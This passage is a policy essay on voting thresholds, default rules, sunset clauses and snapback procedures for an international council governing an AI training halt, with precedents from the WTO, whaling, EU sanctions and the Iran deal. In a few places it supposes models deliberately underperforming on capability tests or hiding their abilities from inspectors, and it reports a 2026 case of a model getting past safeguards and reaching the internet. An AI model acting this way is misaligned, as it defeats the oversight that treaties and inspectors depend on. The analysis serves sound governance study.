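Even cumulative counting fails if the same amount of compute becomes more dangerous over time. If training methods improve threefold a year, then after about two years a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP will allow models that would have needed 10^25 at the start, and after a little over eight years, models that would have needed 10^28. By then the council would have gone through the whole schedule without holding a vote. If restrictions on research slowed the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the first tenfold gain would still take less than six years.

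To correct for this, the council could measure increases in effective compute, which counts better methods as extra computation. Keeping the cap at 10^24 for two years would then count as a ninefold increase and need nine votes. Scher and colleagues expect that monitoring training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would help the technical body track any improvement in methods and adjust the limits. But small disagreements about the rate of improvement compound quickly. Over five years, a twofold yearly improvement makes training 32 times as efficient, and a fourfold improvement makes it about 1,000 times as efficient. The formula would require ten votes to keep the cap unchanged in the first case and twelve in the second.

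Under the MIRI agreement, training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, which the technical body can change subject to a veto. Approving a method that makes training ten times as efficient has much the same effect as raising the compute cap tenfold. The schedule of voting thresholds should therefore cover additions to the list as well as increases in the cap, and an addition should need as many votes as the equivalent increase in compute.

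A treaty could instead base its thresholds on what AI systems can do. Finke suggests limits on systems that can copy themselves without help, do a large share of today's cognitive work or carry out cyberattacks of a certain severity. Such limits would not loosen as training methods improved, and he thinks they might match the danger well enough that they would not need to be relaxed later.

Capability levels are hard to check because the council would have to vote on a training run before anyone could measure what the model can do. Finke also points out that nobody has defined them in a way that withstands deliberate evasion. A developer that wanted a lower threshold would have a reason to make its model do badly on the tests.

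Honest testers can disagree too. METR's highest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was more than twenty times its lowest. If R rose in proportion to the time horizon, that difference alone would move the threshold by almost two votes. Finke notes that governments might also disagree about which capabilities are valuable enough to leave unrestricted.

A council could base the voting threshold on compute and use capability as a second limit. The MIRI agreement already lets the technical body pause a monitored run if the model shows worrying capabilities. If the council raised the cap to 10^26 FLOP, it could list in advance the capabilities that would stop a run early and require a new vote at a higher threshold. A model that hid its abilities during training could get past the capability limit, but the run would still have to stop at 10^26 FLOP.

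## What happens when the vote fails

A threshold of ten votes out of fifteen can protect cautious governments or impatient ones, depending on what happens if no proposal passes. A standing halt continues until a vote lifts it, so any six members can prevent training from resuming. A sunset clause ends the halt on a fixed date unless a vote renews it, so any six members can end the halt by withholding their votes.

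Each threshold for lifting a standing halt therefore has an equivalent for renewing an expiring one. A sunset clause gives a blocking minority the same power to keep the halt in place if renewal takes only as many votes as that minority has, n − q + 1. On a council of fifteen, needing eleven votes to lift the halt is equivalent to needing only five to renew it. Under simple majority both numbers are eight. Negotiators who wanted a sunset clause and strong protection against premature resumption would have to let a minority renew the halt, which many governments would resist. (Snapback, which restores restrictions unless a vote stops it, relies on the same inversion.)

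### Four defaults compared

The table applies four defaults to a council of fifteen whose members judge independently and are right 70% of the time.

| If the council can't agree | Members who can relax the halt | Chance of relaxing it when that is safe | Chance of relaxing it when that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| The halt stands unless ten vote to lift it | 10 | 72% | 0.4% |
| The halt expires unless ten vote to renew it | 6 | 99.6% | 28% |
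| The halt renews itself unless eight object | 8 | 95% | 5% |
| The cap rises tenfold unless ten vote to stop it | 6 | 99.6% | 28%, for one step |

If the halt stays in force when the vote fails, the main risk is that it becomes locked in. The governments happiest with the halt gain bargaining power because they get what they want if talks fail. Six governments that profit from the halt could demand a share of the revenue from new AI systems in exchange for their votes, even if they privately agreed that lifting the halt was safe.

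With a sunset clause, the main risk is that training resumes too early. If the cost ratio is 100 and the prior is even, the average loss per vote is 13.9 units, compared with 0.32 for a standing halt with the same threshold. Frequent renewal votes increase this risk. If training stayed dangerous and members made a fresh judgment each year, the halt would have only about a 20% chance of surviving five annual votes.

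A halt that needs renewal also gives more bargaining power to governments that want to loosen it. Suppose six governments with frontier developers offer to renew the halt only if the cap rises to 10^26 FLOP. The other nine might reject that increase if the halt would otherwise continue, but accept it if the alternative is no cap. If the six feared an unrestricted race as much as the nine did, their threat to let the halt lapse would be a bluff, but the nine would have to guess whether it was.

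A halt that renews automatically unless a majority objects takes as many votes to end as a standing halt that a simple majority can lift. In practice, though, the question comes up on a fixed date, and a government that stays silent or misses the meeting helps keep the halt in place. The members in the middle decide the outcome. At a cost ratio of 100, eight objections are too few to justify ending the halt, and the best threshold is again eleven.

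The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses an extreme form of this default in disputes. On 24 November 2026, the United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel to rule on American tariffs. If Brazil makes a second request, the United States cannot block it alone, according to Veja's *EUA barram avanço de ação brasileira contra tarifaço de Trump na OMC*. The panel then goes ahead unless every member, including Brazil, agrees to stop it.

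A default that moves in stages limits the effect of one failed vote. In the schedule from the previous section, R was 10 for a tenfold increase, which would bring the average loss in the last row down to about 1.4 units. But the effects of failed votes add up. If nine members wanted to stop every increase and six did not, the cap would go from 10^24 to 10^28 in four steps without the council ever approving one. The six would have less to threaten the others with than under a sunset clause, but they could still get the increases by waiting.

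The treaty could let automatic increases continue only up to a scale of training that the world had already survived, and require a vote for anything larger. It would also have to account for better training methods, which increase the capabilities developers can reach under even a fixed cap, much as a staged default would.

### When today's decision becomes tomorrow's default

In the comparison so far, members vote only on whether lifting the halt is safe. They may also care how the decision will affect their position next year. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic collective choice with endogenous status quo*, study negotiations in which the last agreement stays in force until the parties reach a new one. Circumstances change, so both sides sometimes want the same policy, but each knows they will disagree again later.

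Suppose an alarming incident makes a halt worth three units this year to a government with frontier developers. The government expects to lose one unit in each later year of the halt, and it thinks other governments would block lifting the halt for ten of those years. Joining a standing halt would then leave it seven units worse off, so it refuses, even though it wants a halt now. It would join a two-year halt, which would leave it two units better off.

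A cautious government faces the opposite problem. It might think a tenfold increase in the cap is safe today but vote against it because, if new evidence looked worse, ten members would have to agree to lower the cap again.

These fears reinforce each other because when each side expects the other to hold out, the default matters more, and both have more reason to hold out. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, Dziuda and Loeper (2011), two voters prefer the same policy on average, and both must agree to any change. They want different policies 34% of the time but, by the paper's calculation, vote for different policies 77% of the time. The published version shows that even voters with very similar preferences can reach complete gridlock if they are patient enough.

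Higher thresholds make this worse. If the council's members are ranked from the keenest on training to the most cautious, and any change takes ten votes, lifting the halt requires the tenth member's support and restoring it requires the sixth's, so nothing changes until both agree. With a threshold of twelve, the twelfth and fourth members must agree, and they are further apart and have more to fear from each other. Under simple majority, the eighth member decides both whether to lift the halt and whether to restore it, so that member can always reverse a decision later and has no reason to vote strategically. The threshold formula leaves out this argument for simple majority, though the argument assumes that a bad decision can be reversed.

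A rule that favours the halt can reduce the time training is halted. Dziuda and Loeper give a three-voter example that applies easily to a halt. Under simple majority, training would be allowed 69% of the time. Suppose instead that two votes can impose the halt but lifting it takes all three. If voters ignored the future, training would be allowed only 55% of the time. But the voters who are keener on training know how hard it would be to lift a halt, so they almost never agree to one, and training is allowed more than 99.9% of the time.

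Dziuda and Loeper's remedy is to fix the default in advance, so that it doesn't depend on the last decision. Voters can then respond to present circumstances without worrying about how their decision will affect later votes. They see this as an argument for sunset clauses. An AI treaty could make the halt itself expire, so that the default is always unrestricted training, or it could make every increase in the cap expire, so that the default is always the original halt. Either would weaken the incentive to hold out, but the second is much safer when R is high.

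Temporary increases would not fully restore the old situation, because developers would still have the models they had trained in the meantime. The gain from a fixed default depends on choosing a good one. Dziuda and Loeper prove that some fixed default always does at least as well for the group as a whole, but it may have to vary with circumstances, as some countries' retirement ages vary with life expectancy. A halt council could similarly tie its default to safety tests, but governments would then fight over the tests.

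### Finke's five-year agreement

Finke imagines an agreement between China and the NATO states, thirty-three governments in all, under which a new organisation would draft the conditions for relaxing the cap. He recommends that the agreement end after five years. If the governments can't agree on the conditions by then, they may agree to extend the halt by two years or to terminate it.

Finke doesn't say what happens if the governments agree on none of these things. Since the agreement is meant to end after five years, it would presumably expire. He also doesn't say how many governments must support an extension or whether they can extend the halt twice. If an extension needs everyone's consent, any one of the thirty-three governments could end the halt by refusing both the conditions and the extra two years.

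This weakens his argument that unanimous acceptance would keep the conditions from being too lax or too strict. A government that wants lax conditions can reject strict ones and wait for the halt to expire. A cautious government that rejects lax conditions may end up with no halt at all, so it has to accept almost anything better than that. If the halt continued until everyone agreed, the impatient governments would be under pressure to compromise instead. One more sentence in the agreement could fill the gap, and would determine which side had to make concessions.

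A known expiry date also lets companies plan ahead. Finke points out that developers who are confident the agreement won't be renewed could use the remaining time to prepare for a larger effort by building data centres, stockpiling chips and designing their next models, then start training the day after the halt ended. He thinks governments might have to extend the restrictions to cover such preparations, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. Everyone would also know when to lobby, and a company with an expensive data centre standing idle would have a strong reason to oppose renewal.

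Finke still sees advantages in a fixed time limit. Nobody can dispute whether the date has arrived, governments have used such limits before, and one could serve as a stopgap while negotiators work on something better. A standing treaty can also be easy to end if the threshold is a single country. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, any one power could end the treaty for everybody after about fourteen years by giving two years' notice, without a vote. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended two years later.

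### The WTO's ban on digital tariffs

On 20 May 1998, the WTO's members agreed to continue their practice of not charging customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloaded software. They had to renew this moratorium by consensus, usually at ministerial conferences about two years apart. It lapsed in 1999 and 2003, when conferences in Seattle and Cancún collapsed over other issues, and members later revived it. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) describes how members repeatedly used renewal as leverage as digital trade grew. In 2022, India, Indonesia, South Africa and others threatened to block it, and members added an explicit expiry date of 31 March 2024, which they could extend. In 2024 they set a new date of 31 March 2026 at the latest, without mentioning renewal.

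The next conference took place in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. The United States had wanted to make the moratorium permanent but offered to accept an extension of nearly five years. Brazil and Türkiye wanted two years. India and South Africa dropped their earlier demand that the moratorium expire. According to the US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), 164 members agreed to an extension until 31 December 2030, but Brazil and Türkiye blocked it. There was no formal vote. The moratorium ended because the two sides in the final dispute, which both wanted an extension, couldn't agree on its length.

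If the moratorium had lasted until members agreed to end it, the same two objections would have left it in place. A halt council could fail in the same way if every member wanted to continue the halt, but some wanted two years and others five. The treaty could avoid this by making the shortest proposed extension take effect automatically.

The timing didn't help, because renewing a treaty that expires on the last night of a conference depends on the stamina of whoever is still there. Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026) quotes a later paper in which Cameroon complained that most ministers leave these conferences after two days, before the decisions start. In May, Türkiye announced that it would no longer block a temporary extension, but *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (McLoone, 2026) reported that the moratorium was still lapsed after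 a General Council meeting in October.

The lapse has so far done less harm than the end of an AI halt might. No WTO member had charged the duties before, partly because they are hard to collect, and Jose doesn't expect countries to start immediately. From 8 May, 23 members also promised not to charge one another. That promise protects trade among them whatever other countries do, but an AI halt among 23 states would not protect anyone from a dangerous model trained elsewhere. After the first lapse, members extended the moratorium retrospectively, two years late. Extending an AI halt retrospectively could not undo the training of a dangerous model.

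### The whaling moratorium

The whaling moratorium has the opposite default. The International Whaling Commission needs three-quarters of the votes cast to change catch limits. On 23 July 1982, it voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. That was one vote more than it needed. The decision required the commission to carry out a comprehensive assessment by 1990 and consider other limits then, but the limits would stay at zero unless three-quarters voted to change them.

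A duty to review is much weaker than a sunset clause. In 2006 the International Whaling Commission voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the moratorium on commercial whaling was no longer necessary, but the declaration had no legal force. Ending the moratorium required a three-quarters majority, which was 49 of the 65 votes cast. If renewing the moratorium had required that majority instead, 17 members could have ended it, and the 32 who defended it would have lost.

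Whaling states found other ways to avoid the moratorium. Norway had formally objected, which exempted it under the convention, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. In 2018 Japan proposed allowing some commercial whaling again and lost by 27 votes to 41. It left the commission in June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters on 1 July. A restriction that is hard to lift can stay formally in force while the states it restricts most opt out or leave.

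It is hard to call the whaling moratorium a clear case of lock-in, because members disagree about what it is for. Some want to protect endangered stocks, which may recover, while others oppose killing whales at all. An AI halt could similarly outlast its original purpose if some governments came to value it for protecting jobs or limiting a rival. But one state that left an AI halt could put everybody at risk, perhaps before the others understood what it had built. Norway and Japan can hunt whales without endangering people in other countries, and those countries can count the whales and respond over years.

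### Russia's frozen reserves

The European Union's economic sanctions against Russia expire unless all EU governments agree to renew them, normally every six months. This gives the most reluctant government considerable power. In March 2025, the others took four people off the sanctions list to get Hungary to agree to another term. The same rule applied to the EU's 2022 freeze on about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. One veto could have released the money, and the EU could hardly have recovered it by voting again later.

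On 12 December 2025, the EU moved the reserves to a different legal basis, Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers serious economic difficulties and needs only a qualified majority. That is normally fifteen of the twenty-seven governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Hungary and Slovakia voted against. The new regulation forbids returning the reserves to Russia and does not need to be renewed every six months. The other sanctions still required unanimity.

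The governments changed the threshold and the default together, and both changes mattered. If they had adopted a qualified majority but kept the old renewal date, four governments representing more than 35% of the population could still have ended the freeze by refusing to renew it. Because the governments removed the date, the same four can keep the freeze in place. The freeze on Russian reserves also resembles an AI halt in that letting it lapse by accident could do damage that no later vote would undo.

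The EU could make the change because its treaties already contained another procedure and a large majority was willing to use it over two governments' objections. A halt treaty would probably have no such procedure unless its drafters included one. If they did, governments that had joined because of a sunset clause might feel cheated when a majority removed it. A halt would also be harder to enforce than the freeze. Most of the reserves sit with Euroclear, a financial company in Belgium, so the freeze can continue without Hungary's cooperation, but a majority on a halt council would have no comparable control over data centres in a dissenting state.

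## Different thresholds for lifting and for reimposing restrictions

A council that lifts a halt may later see signs that it made a mistake. If it then needs twelve votes out of fifteen to bring the halt back, any four governments that profit from training can prevent it. A treaty could avoid this by requiring many votes to lift the restrictions and few to reimpose them.

The cost ratio supports such a pair of thresholds. With R = 100, p = 0.7 and an even prior, lifting the halt needs eleven votes, because a ten-to-five vote leaves too much doubt about safety. By the same standard, five votes should be enough to restore the halt, since at most ten members would then see safety. If restoring it took eight votes, training could continue after an eight-to-seven vote for safety, when the odds that it was safe would be only about 2 to 1 rather than the 100 to 1 required to lift the halt.

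Cautious governments might also be readier to vote for lifting if they knew that they could reverse the decision with a few allies.

### Twelve votes to lift, six to reimpose

Suppose lifting the halt takes twelve votes and reimposing it takes six. The council votes 12–3 to lift it. If three of the twelve later change their minds, six members can bring the halt back against the wishes of the other nine. Lifting it again would take twelve votes, so all three would have to change back. When ten or eleven members favour training, neither side has enough votes to change the current policy.

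Suppose 12 of 15 voters must agree to lift the halt and 6 must agree to reimpose it. If the vote to lift passes 12 to 3, three voters would have to change their minds to restore the halt. In general, after the narrowest possible vote to lift, this number is the sum of the two thresholds minus the number of voters. If reimposing took four votes, one voter changing their mind would be enough, and if it took three, the losing side could restore the halt immediately.

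The next table shows how often members would reverse themselves if the council voted every year and each member made a fresh judgment that was right 70% of the time. Every row assumes that lifting restrictions takes twelve votes.

| Votes needed to reimpose | Chance per vote of stopping dangerous training | Chance per vote of stopping safe training | Share of the time that safe training is allowed |
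|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | over 99.9% | 70% | 30% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 28% | 52% |
| 8 | 95% | 5% | 86% |
| 12 | 30% | 0.01% | over 99.9% |

With a threshold of six, the council would almost always stop dangerous training, but it would also stop safe training in more than a quarter of years. With eight, it would make far fewer needless stops and miss only a few more real dangers. Which is better depends on the odds, before the vote, that training is safe. At R = 100, six is better only if those odds have fallen below about 6 to 1. A 12–3 vote by independent members puts them at about 2,050 to 1, so the council would need strong new evidence of danger before six became the better threshold.

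A treaty could therefore reserve the lower threshold for stated triggers, such as a failed safety test, a serious accident or the discovery of a hidden training run. Six votes would be enough to stop training after a trigger, and eight would be needed at other times. If a trigger occurred one year in ten when training is safe and one year in two when it is dangerous, the council would stop safe training about 7% of the time and dangerous training about 97%. Governments would still argue about whether a trigger had occurred, so the treaty would have to define each one precisely.

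Waiting periods can prevent repeated attempts to restore the halt. If six votes were enough to restore it and members judged the evidence afresh every month, safe training would continue uninterrupted for a full year only about one time in fifty. After a failed attempt, the treaty could bar another for a year unless a new trigger occurred. A ban on restoring the halt soon after lifting it would be riskier, because it would remove the safeguard when the new models were least familiar.

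The council could also limit how long a reimposed halt lasts. If six votes restored the halt for one year, and keeping it longer took eight, most needless halts would end after that year. Without the limit, they would last more than three years on average, because ending one would take twelve votes. A limit might also make governments more willing to vote for reimposing a halt. Dziuda and Loeper found that voters are reluctant to agree to a halt they know will be hard to lift. A government with mild doubts may not want to cast the sixth vote for a halt that only twelve votes can end. However, with the limit, the council would let a necessary halt lapse about 5% of the time.

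### The Iran snapback

The best-known rule of this kind comes from the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the UN Security Council agreed to lift sanctions. An ordinary resolution to restore them would have needed nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from its permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States).

Resolution 2231 created an easier route, set out in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). Any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance" by another. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. If the resolution failed, the old sanctions returned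 at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day. The complaining state could end the process by reporting that the issue had been resolved.

Because the vote was on continuing the relief, a permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto it. France or the United Kingdom could therefore restore the sanctions alone, by complaining and then vetoing the relief. Germany, which has no permanent seat, would have needed either a permanent member to veto the relief or seven members not to vote for it.

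Britain, France and Germany complained about Iran on 28 August 2025, citing a stockpile of enriched uranium more than forty times the agreed limit, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025). South Korea, which held the Security Council presidency, put the required resolution to continue sanctions relief to a vote on 19 September. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, a Chinese and Russian proposal to extend the deal for six months failed by the same votes. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September.

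The proposal to continue the sanctions relief got only four of the nine votes it required, so it failed without a veto. Nine members opposed it, so the sanctions would also have returned under a rule that let a simple majority reimpose them. The snapback mattered because it kept Russia and China from vetoing the sanctions' return.

A deadline probably influenced the timing. Resolution 2231 and the right to complain under it were due to expire on 18 October 2025. The three governments had offered to extend the resolution if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. When Iran did not, they had to use the right or lose it. A power to reimpose an AI halt would create the same pressure if it had an expiry date.

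China, Iran and Russia called the complaint "null and void". According to Security Council Report, they argued that the three European governments had sided with the United States after it left the deal in 2018, kept some national sanctions, and not tried the deal's other remedies first. Britain answered that a participant only had to give notice of what it believed was a breach. The wording had already been disputed in 2020, when the United States claimed, in a document published by the United Nations (2020), that it could still trigger the snapback even though it had left the deal.

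Under Resolution 2231, either the complaint was valid and the sanctions are in force with no end date, or it was invalid and they ended for good on 18 October 2025. A halt treaty with a similar procedure should therefore specify who may complain and who decides whether a complaint is valid.

The sanctions on Iran returned automatically, but enforcing them requires ordinary decisions that Russia and China can block. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* reports that the committee overseeing the sanctions still had no chair in March 2026, and that the dispute was delaying appointments to the Council's other committees. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that in September the two countries vetoed the mandate for experts to monitor compliance, although eleven members voted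 for it. Russia had also used its veto to end the monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in 2024. Britain maintains that the sanctions on Iran still bind every UN member. An AI treaty could avoid this gap if the vote that restored the halt also restored the inspectors' mandate and budget.

Reimposing restrictions can also lead the restricted state to leave the agreement. Iran warned in 2015 that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments. A government with a leading AI developer might make a similar threat, and a council would have to decide whether a restored halt without that government was better than continued training under inspection.

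### Reverse consensus

The WTO uses an even lower threshold. When a member requests a panel for the second time, the request succeeds unless every member agrees to reject it, a rule called reverse consensus. If a fifteen-member halt council used this rule, any one member could restore the halt. If training were safe and each member independently had a 70% chance of judging correctly, at least one would wrongly judge it dangerous 99.5% of the time.

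Reverse consensus therefore suits steps that do little harm if the complaint is weak. A WTO panel examines the complaint before any penalty, whereas under Resolution 2231 the penalty applies even if nobody has ruled on the complaint. A halt council could let any member demand an inspection or a new safety test, but require six votes to stop training.

### The emergency powers in the AI drafts

Both AI drafts let the Director-General make thirty-day changes when inaction poses a security risk. These changes can apply to the compute cap, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. An emergency cut takes effect at once, whereas under Resolution 2231 sanctions relief continued during the thirty-day waiting period. Immediate effect is better because a developer with thirty days' warning could finish a training run or copy a model to another country.

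After the thirty days, however, the drafts make the previous cap the default. Suppose the MIRI agreement's council has raised the cap to 10^26 FLOP, and an alarming test leads the Director-General to cut it to 10^24. The cut lapses unless the council approves it, and either member can veto it. If the United States wants to keep the lower cap and China doesn't, the cap returns to 10^26 on the thirty-first day. Scher and colleagues value the consensus rule because it makes the limits hard to relax under pressure, but once the council has relaxed them, the rule makes them just as hard to tighten again.

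The *If Anyone Builds It* draft requires a majority of the members present and voting to keep an emergency cut to the cap. If the full council votes, that takes eight votes, so seven governments cannot keep the lower cap on their own.

To favour the stricter cap, a treaty could keep emergency cuts in force until ten of the fifteen members voted to cancel them, so any six members could preserve a cut. This rule should apply only to cuts. The drafts' wording also seems to let the Director-General raise the cap in an emergency, perhaps because a covert project appeared close to superintelligence, and six votes should not be enough to make an increase permanent.

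The MIRI agreement also gives each government a much stronger way to restrict training. Every training run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. If the council raised the cap, which would take both governments, but left this rule in place, either government could still prevent anyone from using the increase by refusing new runs one by one. Neither could use the rule to stop a run that the inspectors had already approved. The technical body could order such a run paused, but each council member can veto the body's decisions.

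Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, starts from the same cap of 10^24 FLOP but expects states to review it at least once a year and lower it as training methods improve. If methods improved threefold a year, the cap would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP within five years just to hold capabilities steady.

Miotti's articles on revising the cap set no voting rule. If governments couldn't agree on a lower figure, the old one would presumably stay in force, so deadlock would loosen the halt. The treaty could instead cut the cap by two-thirds every year unless the council voted to stop the cut. But if the restrictions on research worked well, this schedule would tighten the halt unnecessarily, so the council would need to check it against measured progress.

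### What a restored halt cannot undo

Even if the council restored the halt immediately, the models that developers had trained in the meantime would still exist. Resolution 2231 deliberately left a similar gap by exempting from the returning sanctions any contracts that companies had signed earlier in compliance with the rules.

For AI, the gap would exist even if nobody wanted it. A trained model is a file of parameters, or weights, which anyone with access can copy. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using models whose weights are already public, and propose to limit only further training of them. They argue that a halt must begin before anyone trains a dangerous system, because controlling how people run models would take more invasive measures than controlling training. Miotti would also ban possessing and using models above the cap. His draft requires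 governments to rehearse stopping a training run or cutting off access to a model in an emergency. Governments could enforce such a ban on a company's data centre, but could hardly enforce it on copies that had spread across many countries.

How much a restored halt could reverse depends on how far the resumption had gone.

| Stage of resumption | What the council could still do | What would remain |
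|---|---|---|
| The cap is higher, but no run has started | Prevent the new training | Extra chips and data centres |
| A run is under way | Stop it and delete the unfinished model | What the developers learned |
| A finished model stays in an inspected data centre | Shut it down and delete it | Stolen copies, and any harm done in testing |
| Customers use the model over the internet | Cut off their access | Past outputs and actions, and other models trained on its answers |
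| The weights are public | Limit large-scale use and further training | The copies |
| The training methods are public | Ban them in monitored runs | More capable models from unmonitored runs |

The first three stages are mostly reversible if the developers can keep control of the model and its weights. They may not always manage this. In 2026, an internal OpenAI model got past its safeguards and reached the internet. Once customers are using the model, the council can prevent further harm but can't undo what has already happened. Publishing the weights or methods is irreversible.

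A treaty could therefore require more votes for the later stages. Suppose R is 100 when a mistake is permanent, and restoring the halt would prevent nine out of ten of the disasters that training in inspected data centres might cause. R for the training stage is then about 10. With p = 0.7 and an even prior, nine votes would be enough to allow the training, while publishing the weights would need eleven.

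The lower threshold is justified only if the council can act in time. Fithian estimates that training a frontier model takes four to six months, so a council that voted once a year might not meet until the run was over. An emergency order could stop the run midway if inspectors had noticed a problem. But if the model hid its abilities during training and testing, inspectors might have no reason to ask for an order until customers were already using it.

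## Consensus and unanimity

The MIRI agreement's council can relax the compute cap only by consensus, and the council in the *If Anyone Builds It* draft must seek consensus before it votes. Under either rule, the difficulty of lifting a halt depends partly on what counts as an objection.

### What counts as an objection

Under a footnote to Article IX of the WTO Agreement, a body has decided by consensus if no member present at the meeting formally objects, as South Centre's *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026) explains. Article 161 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea uses almost the same test, the absence of any formal objection. Under the WTO's wording, a government that sends nobody to the meeting can't block a proposal, whereas under unanimity its absence would defeat it. (Some treaties soften unanimity. In the Council of the European Union, an abstention doesn't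 defeat a proposal that needs it.)

A government can let a text pass by consensus and then dissociate itself from paragraphs it dislikes, as *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) describes. In July 2025 the United States did this with four paragraphs of a UN report on the security of information technology. A halt treaty would have to forbid such dissociation. Otherwise, if the council raised the cap on condition that developers accept more inspections, a government could let the decision pass, dissociate itself from the inspections and still claim the higher cap.

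Consensus can be much laxer than it looks, because a government that objects in front of others risks harming its relations with them. The table assumes that fifteen members judge independently and are each right 70% of the time, but that those who think lifting the halt is dangerous don't always object.

| Chance that a member who sees danger objects | Chance that a safe lifting passes | Chance that a dangerous lifting passes |
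|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% | almost none |
| 50% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 31% | 6% |
| 10% | 63% | 34% |

With a threshold of eleven votes, the figures are 52% and 0.07%. Consensus does worse on both if half of the doubters object, and it lets through a third of dangerous proposals if only a tenth do. The council couldn't easily tell which row applied, because a silent member might agree or might have given up.

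### When the chair overrules an objection

Somebody, usually the chair, also has to judge whether an objection stands. The Law of the Sea convention sets out a procedure for the council that governs seabed mining. The council's president has fourteen days to determine whether any member would formally object to a proposal. If one would, the president convenes a conciliation committee, which has another fourteen days to find a version that everyone can accept or to report why members oppose it.

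The UN climate conferences have no such procedure. Their members have never agreed on a voting rule for substantive matters, so they decide by consensus, and the outcome can depend on whether the chair is willing to declare one. At Cancún in 2010, Bolivia alone objected to the final agreements because it thought they would do too little to limit warming. The chair, Mexico's foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, replied that consensus did not give one country a veto, noted the objection and declared the agreements adopted. Bolivia threatened to go to the International Court of Justice but never brought a case, and the other governments went ahead with the agreements.

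Two years later, at Doha, Russia was trying to object when the Qatari chair declared that a second round of Kyoto Protocol emissions targets had been adopted. Russia, Belarus and Ukraine disliked new limits on using surplus emission allowances from the first round. The decision stood, but in June 2013 the three countries refused to accept the agenda of one of the climate convention's main working bodies, and that body lost its whole two-week session.

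Bolivia could do little to retaliate, whereas Russia and its allies could disrupt the next meeting. Similarly, a chair who overruled a small country's objection to lifting a halt might face few consequences, but a government with thousands of training chips could respond by sending the inspectors home. Overruling objections also, in effect, lowers the threshold from every member to nearly every member, without a rule for how many objections are enough to block a decision.

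### The weapons talks in Geneva

In November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. A month earlier, 163 states had backed such negotiations in a vote at the UN General Assembly, with five against and nine abstaining, according to *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* in The Straits Times. Russia began the conference by objecting to the presence of observers, which blocked the agenda and pushed much of the week's work into closed, informal meetings. The chair worked within the objections instead of overruling them. Russia had used a similar objection in 2024, according to Varella (2024), *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*.

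The talks ended on 21 November. The parties gave themselves two more years to "elaborate" an accord but did not commit to binding rules, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times). *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that a group of government experts will recommend whether the result should be legally binding. Procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how well states were observing the existing convention.

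One diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. But Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia, according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also opposed a binding law, according to РБК-Украина's *Россия не сняла возражений*, which relays reporting by The Guardian. None of these six was among the five countries that voted no at the General Assembly.

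Ebo and Prizeman describe the same pattern in nuclear disarmament talks, where consensus lets states hide behind the one delegation that objects. A halt council might make major concessions to the only government that objected to lifting the halt, and then find that another government had been relying on that objection and would now object itself.

Journalists described consensus as a requirement in Geneva, but the official records suggest it was a custom at least as much as a written rule. In the United Nations' *Final Document* (2001) from an earlier review conference, the president affirms, with regard to Rule 34 of the rules of procedure, that the parties had proceeded by consensus and had taken no decisions by vote. This describes past practice and does not forbid a vote. The preparatory committee's agenda for the 2026 conference, which appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review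 Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, included confirming the rules that the parties had adopted in 2016. The expert group that did the preparatory work, however, had a mandate that explicitly required it to work and adopt its report by consensus, according to a United Nations document from 2025.

Even a council that requires consensus to lift a halt could therefore avoid part of Russia's tactic by deciding its agenda and other procedural questions by majority vote. The review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, have such a rule.

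### What happens if consensus fails

The NPT review conferences may also vote on matters of substance. If all efforts at consensus have failed, the president postpones the decision for 48 hours and can then call a vote. To pass, a decision needs two-thirds of the states present and voting, including at least a majority of those taking part in the conference. Ebo and Prizeman report that no review conference has ever adopted a decision this way. Most states think an outcome without consensus would be politically weak, and the nuclear powers could make it impossible to carry out. Because nobody expects a vote, the option puts little pressure on an objector. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed outcome, and BASIC, a nuclear policy think tank, describes a third such failure since.

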